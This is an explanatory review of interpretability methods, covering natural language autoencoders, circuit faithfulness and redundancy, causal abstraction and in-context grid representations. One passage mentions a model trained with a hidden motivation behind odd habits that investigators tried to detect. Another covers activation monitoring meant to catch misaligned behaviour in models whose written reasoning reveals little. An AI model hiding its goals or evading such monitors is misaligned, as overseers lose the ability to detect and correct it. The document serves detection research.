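A sentence can express a conditional rule more directly than a list of features can. Some translation methods still produce single words, such as the Jacobian lens, which uses a linear map at each layer to list the concepts that an activation represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably finds intermediate results in a model's reasoning. On the faulty sums, a lens might show 6 before the final 7, but the rule "add one to the sum" would be much harder to recognise from single words.

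*LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using examples paired with answers. This is a problem for few-shot rules because the researcher couldn't write the training answers without knowing which rule the model was following.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the need for such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average error

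$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructed activation. The two copies first practise on summaries of the preceding text, which keeps the descriptions readable. After that stage they typically account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished versions reach 60% to 80%.

A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the description includes the rule. Tang and colleagues found the information about a relation in roughly 70 of 4,096 directions. If the variance were spread evenly, those directions would hold less than 2% of it, so a description could omit the relation with very little effect on the score. The variance isn't actually even, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

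Some causal evidence also suggests that the descriptions reflect what the model will do. When Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, *mouse* and *house* became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time. The same procedure could test a description of the faulty sums. Changing "one too high" to "two too high" should change the answer from 7 to 8.

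### Invented details

The description of the couplet also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket, which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims usually fit the general theme of the text, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading descriptions for themes and checking them by other methods. This works less well for few-shot rules, because the answer depends on details. For example, a description could be right that the sums are slightly wrong but mistaken about whether they are off by one or by two.

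The training objective may be part of the problem. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that two descriptions can carry different information and still earn the same reward. Suppose an activation is a single number. Under one description, −1 and 1 are equally likely. Under another, 0 has a probability of 3/4, and −2 and 2 have a probability of 1/8 each. In both cases, the best single guess is 0 and its expected squared error is 1. Lek and colleagues train the verbalizer on the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this kept the gains in useful information and limited the increase in invented claims.

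In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training. Claims that could be checked against the text became substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. But checking claims against the text can't settle which rule a model follows if the demonstrations fit several. For *aaba*→*b*, "give the third letter" and "give the odd one out" are both true of the prompt.

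Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a model to produce example texts that strongly activate a given direction. Unlike a free description, these examples can be checked by running them through the original model. The trained model might produce *hot and cold* and *big and small* for a task vector's direction. The reader would then have to work out what the examples have in common, which is itself a few-shot induction problem.

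### Tests that come close to few-shot rules

The closest tests use multiple-choice questions with a mark next to one option. In a version by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a prompt contains about 30 questions, and the mark is either always on a correct option or always on a wrong one. They test whether an NLA's description states which of these patterns the prompt follows. The model could pick up this rule from the prompt, but Bazzani and Mossing note that the description only has to state a fact about the text, not how the model arrives at its answer.

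The researchers' own version tests whether the NLA's descriptions reveal what influenced the model's answer. They give Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it answers the last question wrongly, they remove the mark and see whether the answer changes. Another model then uses the NLA's description of the activation at the last mark to judge whether the mark had influenced Qwen. Performance improved during the first 100 steps of training and then levelled off. Giving the NLA activations from more layers and earlier positions didn't help.

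Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who found that several activation-based methods were no better than using the transcript alone to predict how prompt edits would change behaviour. If that holds for few-shot prompts, an NLA might name the rule in the demonstrations without revealing whether the model relied on it.

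Other results are more encouraging. Qwen3-8B was usually better at telling when a book was written, how old a blogger was or what an essayist's native language was from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. So the descriptions can bring out information that a model has but doesn't readily report. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so an NLA has less to add. Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits. Investigators using NLAs identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, while those using other tools did so in less than 3%. But that motivation came from training, and a rule induced from a prompt may leave a different trace.

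Bazzani and Mossing also tested mathematics problems that Qwen had to answer without writing out steps. They counted a description as successful if it mentioned a technique plausible for the problem and the answer. This criterion wouldn't distinguish the technique Qwen used from one the verbalizer inferred, because the verbalizer is also a language model that can do mathematics. On few-shot prompts, a verbalizer could similarly recover the demonstrations from the activation and induce its own rule from them.

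None of these tests gives a model an unfamiliar mapping and checks whether the description matches the rule behind the model's answers, so they don't show how often NLAs find such rules or invent them. A direct test could use examples that fit both "smallest number" and "number in the middle position", followed by queries for which the two rules give different answers. Prompts with randomly paired inputs and outputs would show how often the NLA reports a rule when there is none.

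### Anthropic's change of priorities

Despite these uncertainties, researchers are shifting some of their effort from complete circuits to tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now puts more weight on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says the team increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misaligned behaviour and to catch it during training and deployment, partly by monitoring activations directly. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

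One of Lindsey's reasons applies directly to single-pass induction. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what it writes may reveal less about how it reached an answer. To catch a model following an unstated rule, a monitor only has to name the rule correctly, so it could succeed without explaining how attention heads extracted the rule from the demonstrations.

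## Testing whether a proposed mechanism is the right one

A monitor succeeds if it identifies the right rule. Proposing a circuit is a stronger claim, that certain components produce the answer in a certain way. Researchers usually judge that claim by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary components. The circuit for off-by-one sums didn't fully meet the first two criteria.

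*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures faithfulness, $F$, and completeness, $C$, with ratios of probabilities:

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}.$$

$P_{\text{full}}$ is the probability that the intact model gives the expected word. $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with the circuit's neurons set to zero. A perfect circuit has $F=1$ and $C=0$. An 11-neuron circuit in the paper has $F=0.95$ and $C=0.2$, so without those neurons the model still gives the expected word a fifth of its original probability.

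### Two redundant heads

Suppose that in the faulty sums, heads A and B both carry the signal "add one" to the final position. A later MLP raises the logit of 7 if it receives the signal from at least one of them.

| Heads in the circuit | Answer with only these heads | Answer of the full model without them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| A and B | 7 | 6 |

Ablating either head alone doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither head matters. The circuit with only A is faithful but incomplete, because the model still answers 7 without A. The circuit with both heads is complete but looks too large, because removing A has no effect. *Interpretability in the Wild* uses a stricter test, which also measures the effect of removing a head after other parts of the circuit have been removed. Once B is gone, removing A changes the answer to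 6, so A belongs in the circuit.

That test takes a lot of compute. The 18 heads that Ye, Jia and Ren found for off-by-one sums have $2^{18}$, or 262,144, subsets, so researchers test only some of them.

Real models contain similar cases. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the answer is *Mary*. Removing any one of three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This redundancy is odd because the three connections form a single path, so removing any one should block it.

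The result of a test also depends on how the researcher ablates. Chen and colleagues ran an automatic circuit-finding method repeatedly with the same threshold and two kinds of ablation. The method kept 353 connections on average when they replaced the removed activations with activations from other prompts, and 2,195 when they set the removed activations to zero. The order in which the method visited the heads of a layer also changed the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes circuits that change when researchers swap in different but equivalent examples.

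*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes two more criteria. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts recur from one example to the next, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits of unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole components were consistent but not specific, while circuits made of single MLP neurons were specific but not consistent. Most methods average their scores over many examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes every example involves the same computation. If a model handles some past-tense prompts by rule and others by similarity, the averaged circuit may not describe either process.

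### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

If an activation has two numbers, $h=(a,b)$, and later layers use only $w\cdot h$ with $w=(1,0)$, a probe can read $b$ perfectly even though changing $b$ never changes the output. This is why Cheng and Zhang could identify the task with 100% accuracy at positions where replacing the activation never switched the task.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested separately whether removing an attention head harms the behaviour, whether a probe can read the task from the head's output, whether restoring that output repairs the harm, and whether moving the output into another prompt transfers the operation. The tests covered arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

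In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of problem. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage caused by ablating that head. Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding rise was 1.338 nats. The operation made no visible difference, so the head was carrying general information about its prompt, and the experiment does not show a transfer of addition.

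In the paper's main comparison, eight heads or groups of heads passed the first three tests, but none of them passed the fourth. The method can detect a transferable state in some conditions. A function vector raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it failed when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that these models have no transferable state for an operation. The full test also covered only about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, and its prompts requested an operation outright. On few-shot prompts, the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues did override conflicting demonstrations, but those vectors were whole residual streams, which contain much more than one head's output.

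Gao and Gao compared each group of heads in a few-shot circuit with random heads from the same layers. The twenty strongest writer heads together carried 64% to 92% of the effect of a sentence's class on the label token. Removing six named writer heads, however, had no more effect than removing six random heads, so the evidence supports a role for the group but not for those six in particular.

### Many explanations for one small network

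More than one explanation can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could list all its circuits. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits that compute XOR on their own, then for logic gates that the neurons in each circuit could represent. A single neuron often fits more than one gate, as these invented activations show:

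| Inputs | Activation | Counted as 1 above 0.2 | Counted as 1 above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "or" with the lower threshold, but "and" with the higher one. The network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out each one's intermediate steps. They counted a match only if swapping activations between inputs always had the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total.

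Widening a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A pretrained language model is much larger than these networks but has also learned many more tasks, so it's hard to say which effect would dominate.

The XOR result may not carry over to few-shot circuits, because XOR has only four distinct inputs to test an explanation against, while a few-shot circuit has to work on any number of new prompts. Méloux and colleagues concede that language models may differ, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle which one was right in their experiments either.

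For many purposes, it is reasonable to accept an explanation if it predicts what the model will do and allows people to control it. If two accounts of the off-by-one sums give the same predictions for every new prompt and every intervention, it matters little which one we choose. But if their predictions have matched only on the prompts tested so far, they may differ on the next one.

### When the translation does the computing

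Matching an algorithm's steps to a network is called causal abstraction. It needs a translation between the two, since an intermediate value such as "the ordinary sum is 6" may be spread over many neurons. The usual test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save the hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Apply an invertible map $\phi$ to both, so that certain coordinates of $\phi(h)$ stand for the intermediate value.
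3. Copy those coordinates from $\phi(h_s)$ into $\phi(h_b)$, and translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$.
4. Finish the run and check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The definition doesn't limit how complicated $\phi$ can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that every input produces a different hidden state and that the network can still reach every possible output from each layer.

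In the proof, each hidden state belongs to only one input, so $\phi$ can recover the input, run the algorithm itself and write the intermediate value into the chosen coordinates. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can select a hidden state from which the remaining layers give the required output. The second assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The map therefore performs the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

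This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia models for the task with *Mary* and *John*, and the maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which had not learned the task.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training, and the match improved roughly as the model's ability did. They find this restriction appealing but can't justify it formally, and there is evidence that models store some information non-linearly. Testing on new material may be a better safeguard. When the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, the flexible non-linear maps did poorly, so they had probably memorised a great deal about particular names.

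This objection mostly doesn't apply to the few-shot circuits for sums, labels and patterns, because the researchers swapped whole activations or head outputs without training a map. Yang and colleagues trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB, but they tested it on words it was not trained on.

### One circuit or many

Chen and colleagues question the idea of a circuit itself. They argue that circuit research assumes, usually without saying so, that each ability belongs to a unique or nearly unique sparse part of the network. To test this assumption in GPT-2, they searched for a circuit and then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

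On the task with *Mary* and *John*, the two searches found circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each circuit gave the right name every time when run alone, but the two shared only 96 connections. Removing either one from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing. The searches also found similar pairs on all the other tasks tested.

Their explanation is that a model's answer is a sum of many contributions, and many different subsets of these have nearly the same sum. Suppose twelve components each add 0.5 to the right answer's lead, and a lead of more than 2 is enough. Any five components are then sufficient, so there are 792 possible circuits of that size, some of which share no components.

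This explanation understates the evidence for a shared core. The two circuits have 96 connections in common despite the penalty, about twice the 46 expected from random sets of the same sizes. When Chen and colleagues ran twenty searches, eleven connections appeared in every circuit, whereas twenty random sets would almost certainly have none in common. Those eleven connections alone were enough to get over 90% of the names right.

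They reply that the core isn't essential. When they split the sentences by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each order that used none of the three most important connections. But those circuits may be solving an easier problem. If the answer is always the first name in the sentence, a circuit can succeed by copying that name, without identifying who is giving the book.

It is still risky to call any traced circuit *the* mechanism, because a circuit can be sparse without being unique. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims sparsity in its title, but the rival circuits in GPT-2 are also sparse, each with under 4% of the connections. Using learned features doesn't remove the problem. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features, and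 that features from a model with random weights get similar interpretability scores. Circuits are also not the only way to describe a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as machines moving between a few states.

### A map of a grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged unrelated words, such as *apple* and *sand*, on a grid. They gave a model only a random walk over the grid, in which each word is followed by one of its neighbours. With a long enough walk, Llama-3.1-8B predicted valid neighbours, and its average activations for the words, plotted in two dimensions, came to resemble the grid. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had reorganised its representations in a way that let it do the task.

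*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Arditi (2026) attributed the accuracy to induction heads. These heads can copy a word that followed *apple* earlier, and any such word is a neighbour of *apple*, so the copied word is always a valid answer. Ablating the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy but left the grid intact, so the grid alone wasn't enough for good predictions.

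The grid itself could be a by-product of previous-token heads, because in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. A ring of words, which Park and colleagues also tested, makes the effect easy to calculate. Give each word its own perpendicular unit vector $e_i$, and add the average of its two neighbours:

$$r_i = e_i + \tfrac12\,(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1}).$$

After one round of mixing, neighbouring words have a cosine similarity of $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$, words two steps apart have $0.25/1.5 \approx 0.17$, and all others have 0, so vectors that had no structure now reflect the ring. In Llama, ablating previous-token heads did disrupt the grid. But this account is incomplete, because those heads are active from the start of the prompt and the grid becomes clear only much later.

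Kowalyshyn and colleagues reply that the model both copies and infers the structure. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found the two layouts in separate directions of the activations, whereas they would expect copying to blend them. However, the activations matched the ring less well as the prompt got longer, with the score for the match rising from 0.785 to 0.828 (lower is better).

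They also moved late activations at the final token from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. The model then favoured grid neighbours, including pairs that had never occurred in the ring prompt. But those pairs could have occurred in the grid prompt, and a late activation may already contain an answer copied from it, which weakens this evidence. Their steering experiment is more persuasive. Adding one averaged "grid minus ring" direction to new prompts produced 45% of the full shift in preference, while random directions did almost nothing. However, the direction had much less effect on pairs that the prompt hadn't shown.

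A model can predict the next step of a walk by copying, so that task is a poor way to separate these accounts. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori et al., 2026) found that models form such maps but have trouble using them for anything else. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) follows the walk with demonstrations such as *lime*→*fig*, each of which moves two steps to the right. The two words are never adjacent in the walk, so a model can't answer by copying the next word. The paper reports that the demonstrations get models to use the map, and it counts a map as present only if it contributes causally to the predictions.

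### Larger models and longer reasoning

No study covered here has traced a few-shot circuit in a frontier model. The largest models in the circuit studies have about 70 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Quirke tested no reasoning models and no models above 8 billion parameters, and Gao and Gao exclude long-form tasks. Researchers generally can't patch activations in the strongest models unless they work for the companies that own them.

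Results from small models may broadly carry over to larger ones. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of head in three families of models, though different heads filled each role. A frontier model might well use readers and writers too, but researchers would have to find them again, and a larger model can hold more redundant parts. Interpreting a circuit takes considerable work even in favourable cases. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers trained models to have few connections and picked tasks whose circuits looked simple, and they still spent about a day interpreting each circuit.

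These tests are harder to apply when a model writes out its reasoning. Activation patching usually relies on two runs whose tokens line up. If a patch changes one word of the reasoning, everything after it may differ, leaving no matching position from which to take the next activation. Faithfulness is also harder to define, because a circuit could reproduce the model's final answer while generating quite different intermediate text.

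A model's written reasoning can be redundant with the demonstrations, just as the two heads are redundant with each other. Once a model has written "add one to the sum", it can get the rule from either that sentence or the demonstrations, so a researcher may have to remove both to see that the answer depends on them.
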